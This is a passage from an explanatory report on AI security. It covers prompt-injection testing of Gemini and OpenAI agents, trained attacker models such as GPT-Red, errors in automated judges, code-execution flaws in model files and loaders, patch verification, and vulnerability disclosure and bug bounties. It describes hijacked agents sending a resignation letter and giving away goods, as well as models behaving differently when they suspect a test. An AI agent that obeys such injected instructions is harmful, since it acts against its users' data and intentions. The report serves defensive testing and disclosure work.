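The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%, but TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool. The security training had included the email tool but not the calendar, which may explain part of the difference. A company that tested only the email tool would have thought the model was much more secure. Replaying old attacks would also have been misleading. On a separate set of prompts, the success rate of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% when they were used on Gemini 2.5.

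Each rate is the result for the best attack that a method found, so it doesn't estimate how often real users lose data. The tests also assumed that Gemini always retrieved the malicious text, and they excluded the additional protections in Google's products. However, they covered only attacks that need a single extra function call.

### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives rewards for success. Before submitting an attack, the attacking model can try it in a simulator, which returns a full record of the reasoning and actions the browser agent would produce. The attacking model uses this record to revise the attack, and may repeat the process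 several times.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because many harmful tasks take a long series of actions, and the attack's success or failure is clear only at the end. It says its attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

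OpenAI also says that the attacker found strategies its human testers had missed, and that one new class of attacks led to a security update for Atlas. But it published no success rates. A spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

OpenAI expects its access to the agent's private reasoning to keep it ahead of outside attackers, but that advantage depends on the reasoning staying private. The security company Guardio intercepted data that Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity, exchanged with its servers, and saw what Comet's agent flagged as suspicious. The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026) reports that Guardio used this as feedback to revise a fraudulent page until the page deceived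 Comet, which took less than four minutes.

In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for a newer attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained it at the same time as a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task. In early experiments with only one defender, attackers had often settled on a narrow range of tricks. The attacker could change only one tool response or a few ordinary files, and automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules.

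The team tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026). Training does not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could test its attacks on the target. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

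GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and its results again depend on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's message. In the competition scenarios, where the attack is in content the agent retrieves, GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%. On the strongest attacks and the types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues say mistakes in the tests sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

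### When the judge is wrong

Suppose Dunmere runs 10,000 attacks, of which 10 really succeed. Its judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags only 1% of failures:

| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real successes | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 real failures | 100 | 9,890 |

The judge reports 109 successes, and 100 of them are false. Dunmere would measure a success rate of 1.09% when the true rate is 0.1%. In general, if a share π of attacks really succeed, and the judge flags a share *t* of real successes and a share *f* of failures, then the share of its alarms that are real is

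π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

The result depends more on *f* as real successes become rarer, so the problem gets worse as a product becomes more secure.

Many judges make far more mistakes than Dunmere's. *Agentic Security* (2026) estimates that common pattern-matching judges recognise about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of failures. Such a judge would give Dunmere about 3,000 false alarms along with its nine real ones. In one test the paper describes, most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase.

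Language models usually make better judges, but their errors still matter. In *SynChain* (2026), a model judge agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 agent runs. All four disagreements were false alarms, so the judge wrongly flagged at least 4% of failed attacks. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would produce about 400 false alarms.

Changing the judge can change a product's score even if the product gives the same answers. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared Garak's standard judges, which mostly match patterns, with a language model. The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of answers in six of those categories. An added checking step raised the judges' accuracy from 72% to 89%. The checker was itself a language model, although the team also compared its decisions with human labels.

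Model judges do worst on the answers that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model judges with human labels on 6,642 answers and found that the judges did little better than chance. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the human labels cover only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals. But the flagged answers are the ones that end up in a report of successful attacks. For one of the models, an attack that generates many responses appeared the most successful but was the least successful after correction for false alarms. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, since they often made the same mistakes.

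A judge can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of all attacks, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

Dunmere can avoid much of this trouble by checking actions instead of wording, as Shi and colleagues did. For example, it could put a made-up secret in a test inbox and have a program check whether the secret reaches an outside address. But that program would not detect an attack that deletes mail or falsifies a summary. An earlier OpenAI study, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that attackers' goals are too varied for any single judge to cover.

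Fixed grading rules can also fail. In one of OpenAI's tests, the target had to avoid symbols outside a certain set. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the reply as a violation. People should therefore review reported successes before treating them as vulnerabilities.

### What a finding must record

A colleague who wants to confirm the mail leak needs more than the malicious email. The same email may fail against a different model version or with another tool, so the record has to describe the whole test. Dunmere's might look like this:

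| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of the fine-tuned model, with a hash of its weights |
| System prompt | Full text of the developer's standing instructions |
| Tools | Reads inbox and address book; sends mail without asking the user |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and any random seed |
| Input | The user's request, the complete malicious email and its position in the inbox |
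| Test for success | The invented secret reaches the tester's outside address |
| Result | 31 successes in 100 trials, each starting with a fresh inbox |
| Search | 4,000 attempts before this attack was found |

The 100 trials should be new attempts, run after the search has found an attack. If a tool tries 1,000 different attacks that each have a 1% chance of working, about ten will succeed once by luck, and each of those ten will fail on almost every repetition. Recording failures as well as successes lets others calculate how uncertain the success rate is.

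The exact version is hardest to record when another company runs the model, because that company may change or withdraw it without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives this as one reason for testing only open-weight models. A tester without access to the weights should at least note the date and the most specific version name the company provides.

The test environment also has to stay the same. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how Chrome's engineers test their browser agent on thousands of imitation websites, starting every test from an identical state. The agent enters real web addresses, and a program secretly redirects it to the local copies. Google found that an obviously artificial address could lead the model to infer that it might be in a test, and it may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

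Dunmere should also keep the complete log of every trial, including the judge's decisions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously, and that the available logs were not detailed enough to recalculate the results, so they had to run new experiments. With full logs, Dunmere could replace a faulty judge and rescore the old answers without repeating the attacks.

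## Finding and patching vulnerabilities in model files, loaders and serving software

Dunmere's loader runs the code in a malicious file every time, so a tester can confirm the vulnerability with one trial. A programmer can fix it by changing a few lines. Most faults in the software that stores, opens and serves models are similarly easy to confirm and fix. It is harder to find them in large amounts of borrowed code and to make sure that a patch blocks more than the one attack that prompted it.

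### Why opening a model file can run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python runs them when someone loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with arguments stored in the file. These instructions normally reassemble the model's layers, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands while the model is loading.

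Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, has no such instructions. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a safetensors file as essentially a header that describes the contents, followed by raw numbers. The program that opens the file must already have the code to build the model. GGUF, a format for running language models on local machines, also stores weights as plain numbers with a description.

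PyTorch, the library most developers use to build models, still supports pickle, but since late 2024 its default loader has restricted the functions a file can call. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 15.4% of them, at least one model needed a function that the restricted loader forbids. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load.

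Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Developers of new models may be abandoning pickle, but the second figure excludes older repositories, which people still download. Many repositories also keep a pickle copy beside the safetensors one. Dunmere's loader should reject all pickle files, because a loader that merely prefers safetensors could still open the pickle copy.

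### What file scanners catch and miss

People who have to use a pickle file can scan it first. A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and checks which functions they import. ModelScan flags imports on a list of dangerous functions, while Fickling flags any import not on a list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches. None of these tools checks for learned misbehaviour, so all three could pass a file containing Dunmere's backdoored weights.

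Qin and colleagues tested these scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones:

| Scanner | Files scanned successfully | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner failed to read. ModelScan caught only 76 of the 92 malicious files, because it missed seven and could not read another nine. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out at least seven malicious files, because their packaging kept the scanner from finding the pickle data inside. Users should treat a failed scan as a warning.

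False alarms are common because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Hugging Face had labelled 21 files in the popular new repositories "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them by hand and found nothing malicious. DITTO traces how a file uses each suspicious function and uses a language model to assess the purpose. Its accuracy depends on that model. DITTO missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

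DITTO's developers assembled the test files themselves, and future attackers will also use new methods. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that a new kind of attack had a 63% evasion rate against ten scanners and also got past PyTorch's restricted loader.

### Faulty parsers and the Ollama memory leak

A data-only format removes the attacker's easiest way to run code, but the parser, the program that reads the file, may still have bugs. One such bug, CVE-2026-7482, affected Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer or server. The security company Cyera reported it in February 2026.

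The header of a GGUF file gives the size of each block of weights. When Ollama converted weights to a different numerical precision, it used that size without checking that the file contained enough data. If the stated size was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data into neighbouring server memory. It then saved what it had read in a new model file, which an attacker could make the server send to an outside address. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the leaked memory included other users' messages, developers' standing instructions and system settings, which can contain access keys. Ollama is written in Go, which normally prevents this kind of error, but the faulty function bypassed Go's protection.

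GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists severity scores of 9.1 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 8.8 under version 4.0. Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet, and describes Ollama as accepting outside connections by default. According to the GCVE record, Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but many operators change this setting. Operators should check the setting on each server.

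Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February, 23 days after Cyera's report. Version 0.17.1 checks that each block fits inside the file before reading it. Ollama asked Cyera to apply for a CVE identifier, and Cyera applied to MITRE in March without result. Another organisation, Echo, assigned the identifier on 28 April, 62 days after Ollama shared the fix. Until then, administrators who relied on CVE identifiers to find outdated software would have had no entry to match. Cyera had warned Ollama that users might not hurry to install a release that was not marked as a security fix.

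The Hacker News reports that Ollama's update program for Windows did not check an update's digital signature before installing it, so an attacker who controlled the update server could supply a malicious program. This flaw and a related one were still unpatched more than 90 days after researchers disclosed them to Ollama. Users were advised to turn off automatic updates in the meantime, which would also have delayed other security fixes.

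Developers can look for parser bugs by fuzzing, in which a program generates many malformed inputs and checks for crashes or memory errors. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test that combined fuzzing with deliberately altered GGUF files. The test found no memory errors, and no malformed file got past the parser's checks. This is encouraging for the parser tested, but bugs may remain in code that the inputs did not reach.

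### Code named in model metadata

To rebuild a model, a library usually needs the model's weights and settings such as the number and type of layers. These settings often come in metadata stored with the weights. In April 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks told the developers of three libraries that attackers could use this metadata to run code. The libraries were NeMo from NVIDIA, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from researchers at Apple and a Swiss university.

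All three libraries passed metadata to Hydra, a tool that builds the parts of a program from a written description. They needed Hydra only to create their own components, but Hydra would call any Python function named in the metadata, using the arguments the metadata supplied. Uni2TS and FlexTok accepted weights only in safetensors format, so even users who had chosen the safer format were exposed.

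FlexTok's developers fixed the problem in June 2025, NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2, and Salesforce released its fix for Uni2TS on 31 July. According to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*, all three fixes were out by the end of July, less than four months after Palo Alto Networks gave notice. TechRadar gives severity scores of 7.8 for the NeMo flaw and 9.8 for the Uni2TS flaw. It calls the Uni2TS flaw "critical", while Palo Alto Networks describes both as "high".

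The NeMo vulnerability had existed since at least 2020, and Hugging Face hosted more than 700 models in NeMo format in January 2026. Palo Alto Networks had found no malicious files exploiting any of the three vulnerabilities by December 2025.

NeMo's fix is safer than Hydra's. Hydra's fix blocks a list of dangerous function names, but an attacker can refer to the same function by a different name. NeMo's fix looks up what each name refers to and allows only expected components, so its developers do not have to anticipate every dangerous name. Other libraries may need similar fixes. Palo Alto Networks counted almost 50 libraries that are used by models on Hugging Face and rely on Hydra, though not necessarily in an unsafe way.

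### Old vulnerabilities in borrowed packages

Like most such products, Dunmere depends on packages from other developers. Its own developers wrote only a small part of the software around their model. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 open-source language-model repositories, identified 482 Python packages and found 890 published vulnerabilities in them.

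Machine-learning packages accounted for 91.1% of the vulnerabilities. TensorFlow dominates the data, with 200 of the 239 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2021, the peak year, and researchers may have examined it more closely than less popular packages. The high share therefore does not mean that machine-learning packages are generally much less secure than others. The most common problem was denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or stop responding.

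The median time from the release of the first vulnerable version to public disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Developers released fixes for 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure and for 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. They never fixed the remaining 3.1%.

A fix helps only if the projects that depend on the package install it. Of the 33 repositories that listed their dependencies, 25 (75.8%) allowed at least one vulnerable version. Some may never have used the vulnerable part of the package, so the share that attackers could exploit may be lower. Still, Liu and colleagues found that only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted changes that addressed vulnerabilities. When maintainers did update a package, half did so within 11 days of the safe version's release.

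Dunmere can automatically compare its own packages with public vulnerability databases if it has a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components. This is one of the most reliable parts of vulnerability management, but it finds only vulnerabilities that somebody has already reported. Such a check would have missed the typical vulnerability in this study for 56 months.

### How to check a software patch

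To verify a patch, a tester first runs the exploit, a working attack, on the unpatched program and confirms that it succeeds. The tester then applies the patch and confirms that the exploit fails with everything else unchanged. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a control in which the tester removes the patch and confirms that the exploit works again. If it does not, something other than the patch may have stopped it. The tester should also try variants of the attack, and run the program's existing tests to check that legitimate features still work.

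Existing tests alone are not enough to verify a patch, because they mostly cover normal use and may include nothing like the attack. *PatchIsland* (2026) gives the extreme example of a patch that removes an important function. This stops the attack, and the tests still pass if none of them covers that function.

Even a patch by a program's own developers may leave part of the vulnerability open. The developers of PyYAML, a Python library that reads settings files, released a fix for CVE-2020-1747, but it was incomplete and attackers could still run code. The remaining vulnerability received its own identifier, CVE-2020-14343. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists similar cases in Pillow, an image library, and Django, a web framework.

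Wang and colleagues asked 12 language models to patch 23 known vulnerabilities in Python software. They counted a repair as successful only if the original exploit worked before the patch and failed after it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired five. The models often changed the wrong code or wrote patches that could not be applied, so the low score does not measure how often a patch passes ordinary tests but leaves the exploit working. The score is also out of date as a measure of what AI can repair.

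*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) got much better results by pairing two AI agents. One agent wrote an exploit and the other patched the program. The first agent then attacked the patched version, and each new exploit became another test the patch had to pass. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, the system produced acceptable repairs for 98 of 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs.

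In 41 of the 101 runs, however, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the first one. The researchers did not automatically check how different these exploits were from the first, so some may have been minor variations. Still, a developer who tested only the original exploit would have accepted 41 patches that an attacker could get around.

The researchers also wrote exploits that neither agent saw. For each vulnerability, they measured the share of attack routes closed by the official human-written fix that the tested patch also blocked. Patches from the full system blocked 84.7% on average, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single attempt without an exploit to test against.

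Iranmanesh and colleagues also found gaps in human-written fixes. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, they found attack routes that still worked after the official fix. One of these vulnerabilities was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder the user had chosen. A fix in 2016 required each file's path to begin with the path of the chosen folder. This blocked most attacks, but an archive unpacked into "/data/invoices" could still write to "/data/invoices_old", because that path also begins with "/data/invoices". The developers closed this gap in 2025.

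Expert review can find gaps that repeated exploits miss, because a reviewer can check whether the patch corrects the underlying mistake. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such review as usually reliable but too slow for the current backlog. AI is adding to the backlog of patches to review. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) cites one run in which an OpenAI model confirmed and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, at about $1,280 each. At an hour per patch, one expert would need about 24 working weeks to review them.

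Dunmere's loader is small enough to check thoroughly. After patching it, the company should test the original malicious file, then variants that call other dangerous functions, hide the pickle data in a different kind of archive or name a function in the metadata. It should also confirm that customers' ordinary models still load. Dunmere can then rerun the malicious files as regression tests after every later change to the loader. If a test crashes or times out, Dunmere should record the result as inconclusive, as Iranmanesh and colleagues did, because a broken test can look exactly like a blocked attack.

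## Reporting a vulnerability to those who can fix it

Dunmere can only patch vulnerabilities it knows about, so an outsider who finds one first has to tell Dunmere without also telling attackers. Security researchers usually do this through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the vulnerability privately, the vendor confirms it and prepares a fix, and the two agree on when to publish the details. If the vendor does nothing, the finder may publish anyway after a deadline. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, popularised a 90-day deadline.

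The practice of reporting vulnerabilities to those who can fix them goes back about 30 years, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). Researchers have also used it for AI models. For example, a team that got ChatGPT to reveal memorised training data told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing.

### When a model's mistake is worth reporting

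Cattell and colleagues argue that coordinated disclosure doesn't suit models well, because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A spam filter's vendor learns almost nothing from one junk email that gets through, and even thousands may only require an update to the training data. A repeatable way to get any email past the filter is much more useful to report. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable even if they occur only once.

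For many model flaws, a convincing report therefore needs statistical evidence. Suppose a vendor states that its malware detector misses 10% of malicious files, and a researcher finds that it misses 15 out of 100. A detector that met the stated rate would still miss 15 or more about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence. If it missed 150 out of 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but only if the researcher chose a fair sample of files rather than ones the detector was likely to miss.

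The vendor may have data that would show whether a reported vulnerability is real, but outsiders usually can't see it. So a vendor could reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody else can check. Checking is even harder with hosted models, because the vendor may change the model before anyone else can reproduce the problem.

Many flaws fall outside the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, which requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A hiring model that unfairly favours one group of applicants may harm none of these.

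Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, which judges each report against the developer's own description of the system. The developer publishes an extended model card. Its "intent" section explains what the system is for and how well it should perform, and its "scope" section lists known problems that the developer doesn't expect to fix within a year. A report then goes through these steps:

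1. The reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card.
2. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card.
3. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine data that the vendor considers too sensitive to show the reporter.
4. If the vendor or the panel accepts the report, an automated system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, since a later version of the model may bring the flaw back.

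The panel gives reporters an alternative to going public when a vendor rejects their report. A "common use" clause for general-purpose models also allows people to report flaws in a use that the model's card does not mention, if enough people use the model that way.

The main weakness is that vendors write their own cards, so a vendor could avoid many reports by promising very little. One of the proposal's sample exclusions states that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. The common-use clause would not help where the card explicitly excludes a problem.

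The process has had one substantial trial, at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. Longpre and colleagues describe how participants received detailed model cards and filed statistical reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial showed that the process can work at an organised event, but no one yet knows whether a company would accept a panel's ruling against its main product.

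### Twelve reporting systems and one common form

A reporter with good evidence still has to find the right recipient. For the FLARE-AI study, published in June 2026, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI companies, security organisations, incident databases and the OECD, an intergovernmental body. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security programme to 53 for MITRE's database of attacks on AI. Three of the systems allowed anonymous reports, nine offered a route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

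The study identifies five problems in designing such a system:

- Finding the right channel: many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting forms, and fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC.
- Knowing what a channel covers: Google defined four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three in its reward programme. Organisations also classify harms differently, so an answer on one form may have no equivalent on another.
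- Collecting useful details: developers need to know the model's version and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name, and reporters dislike long forms.
- Sharing reports: Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already gone public, which affects how urgently the recipient has to act.
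- Handling illegal evidence: if a model generates child sexual abuse material, keeping or sending the proof may itself be a crime. Few of the systems gave any guidance on this.

FLARE-AI is also the name of the form that Longpre and colleagues built in response. It starts by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. The other two answers determine the type of report:

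| | Someone could exploit it | No malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| Harm has occurred | Security incident | Real-world incident |
| No harm yet | Vulnerability | Hazard |

Suppose a researcher discovers Dunmere's mail leak using only test accounts. The form would treat the leak as a vulnerability, and the researcher would be asked to describe what an attacker would need. Only six fields are required, although a full report can have up to 30. FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the answers, such as the model's developer, CERT/CC and a public database. The researcher chooses among them, and the program sends each chosen recipient a machine-readable report, converted to the recipient's format if necessary. The program stores nothing by default, and the researcher can download the report and send it personally.

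So far there is little evidence of how well this works. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had found before, which exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also leave for future work the flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning. If the researcher found a flaw that Dunmere had inherited from its base model, someone would still have to work out which other models had inherited it.

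### What bug bounties accept

Some companies pay for reports through bug bounties. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March alongside its existing security programme. According to DIGIT, the security programme pays up to $100,000. Anthropic has a public programme for its software, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers selected applicants up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests.

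Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, as SecurityWeek reports. eWeek gives a maximum of $30,000 for Microsoft's Copilot programme in 2025. The programmes cover different things:

| Programme | Main subjects accepted | Main AI exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in its services | Jailbreaks and false answers without a direct security effect |
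| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaked proprietary information, evasion of account restrictions | Jailbreaks, except in private campaigns |
| Anthropic, public | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers |
| Anthropic, by application | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed information on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks |
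| Google | Attacks that alter a victim's account or expose sensitive data | Jailbreaks in the user's own session |
| Microsoft | Manipulated model responses, code injection, faulty access control | Prompt injections that affect only the attacker; flaws in OpenAI's models |

All four companies pay more readily for reports of attacks on other people than for reports of a user making a model misbehave. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google also rewards the first person to report a bug, which is difficult with jailbreaks because it is hard to tell when two are the same. OpenAI's reason, given in its security rules, is that model safety problems are not separate bugs it can fix directly.

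These exclusions concern payment, and the companies still accept jailbreak reports through other channels. But a researcher who expects no reward has less reason to write a careful report, or to write one at all.

OpenAI's safety programme accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. This threshold gives staff attacks they can reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. Dunmere's mail leak worked in 31 of 100 trials, so it would not qualify. Yet an attacker who sent two such emails would have a 52% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

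Anthropic's jailbreak programme also requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them from revealing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. This keeps dangerous techniques from spreading, but it also prevents other researchers from testing whether the fix works.

### Legal protection for researchers

Probing someone else's system may break the provider's terms or the law, so many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow their rules in good faith. Anthropic makes this promise but reserves the sole right to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. Its promise covers research into vulnerabilities and does not mention jailbreaks. OpenAI explicitly extends its protection to research on model behaviour, including the problems its security bounty excludes. Neither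 company protects researchers who make threats or demand payment for their silence.

Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so a researcher who tests several companies' models has to follow several sets of rules at once. The promise also wouldn't stop a prosecutor, or a customer whose data the researcher saw, from taking legal action. Longpre and colleagues describe the US copyright exemptions for research on protected systems as limited.

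### A flaw in many vendors' models

Someone who finds a prompt that jailbreaks models from five companies has to contact all five, because developers seldom share reports, and may have to accept different confidentiality terms from each. Anthropic's public programme allows researchers to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, but its jailbreak programme forbids disclosure outside the programme without permission, even though a jailbreak that works on Anthropic's model might also work on a competitor's. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process for developers to tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them.

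Ordinary software that many products share is easier to handle, because one group of maintainers can write a patch for everyone. OpenAI proposed a plan for such cases in October 2026, after a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Zorz (2026) describes the plan in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. The maintainers and their partners first confirm the flaw and test a fix, then give early notice to organisations that need time to prepare, such as distributors who have to adapt the fix for older versions. They tell governments next, then a wider group of companies, and publish guidance once the patch is out. The maintainers make the final decision on who hears first.

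When a jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company has to change its own model, and a repair that works for one may fail for another. Everyone has to keep the jailbreak secret until the slowest company has fixed its model. If a faster company publishes the prompt with its own fix, attackers can immediately try it on the other four. Coordination is even harder for open-weight models because nobody has a complete list of the people who run them.

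CERT/CC already coordinates software disclosures among several vendors, and FLARE-AI is designed to route shared flaws to it. This would save the finder much of the work. But CERT/CC would still need all five companies to agree on a date, and telling more organisations early increases the chance of a leak.

### More reports and less time

Vulnerabilities are also becoming harder to keep secret because AI helps several people find the same one. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that the 90-day deadline no longer makes sense. When he reported a flaw that let shoppers buy goods for free, he learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He asks how many others found it and didn't report it.

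The 90 days are also supposed to give users a head start, because attackers once needed days or weeks to work out an exploit from a published patch. With help from a language model, Anand worked out such an exploit in 30 minutes for React, a popular web framework. In another case The Decoder describes, a researcher agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors to give them time to prepare patches for a serious flaw. Other people had independently found the same class of vulnerability and published it within hours. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

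These are a few striking cases, and Anand is an experienced security researcher, so they don't establish how quickly a typical attacker could act. But the PHP flaws support his point about simultaneous discovery. The security company Calif found one of them with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. Anand wants vendors to start work on a critical flaw as soon as the report arrives, and researchers to insist on shorter deadlines. OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how long the delay should be, which suggests that it hasn't settled on an answer either.

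A shorter deadline is difficult for vendors who already have too many reports to read. At a forum on AI-assisted vulnerability discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, some participants said that their incoming reports had increased tenfold or more. They complained of duplicates, false alarms and burnout, and said that invalid reports now often look professional. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described reports with fabricated evidence and exaggerated severity. Jessy Ayala, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, described others that cited nonexistent files and functions.

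The forum's participants chose to attend and described their own experience, so their accounts do not measure how much reporting has grown overall. Some had noticed no meaningful change. Others said AI saved them time in reproducing vulnerabilities and drafting records, but usually not enough to offset the time the extra reports took.

In his forum talk "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued that the CVE list exists to name vulnerabilities, and that a longer list does not mean greater danger. The list has grown partly because more organisations identify and report vulnerabilities, including some that would previously have gone unrecorded. Only a small fraction of the vulnerabilities need urgent action. Gamblin would judge progress by how many vulnerabilities attackers exploit and how many get fixed. Another speaker, Robert Hansen,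 supported him, saying that the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers exploit.

Gamblin is right that the number of records is a poor measure of risk, but this does not rebut Anand's argument about how fast attackers can exploit the few vulnerabilities that matter. Nor does it help the people who receive the reports, who have to examine each one to find out whether it is one of those few. The CVE list also leaves out much of their work. Ben Edwards, also of Empirical Security, pointed out that a finding becomes a public record only after people have reviewed it. Maintainers may spend hours on false reports that never appear in the list.

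Several speakers wanted reporters to do more of this work. Stig Palmquist, who works on security for the Perl programming language's package archive, asked for short reports with only enough detail to understand and reproduce the problem. He and others recommended including a working demonstration, a test and, where possible, a proposed patch. Anthropic's public bounty already requires a working demonstration, and the company may close AI-written theoretical reports without investigating them further. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers in the company's open-source security project review the AI's findings before maintainers see them.

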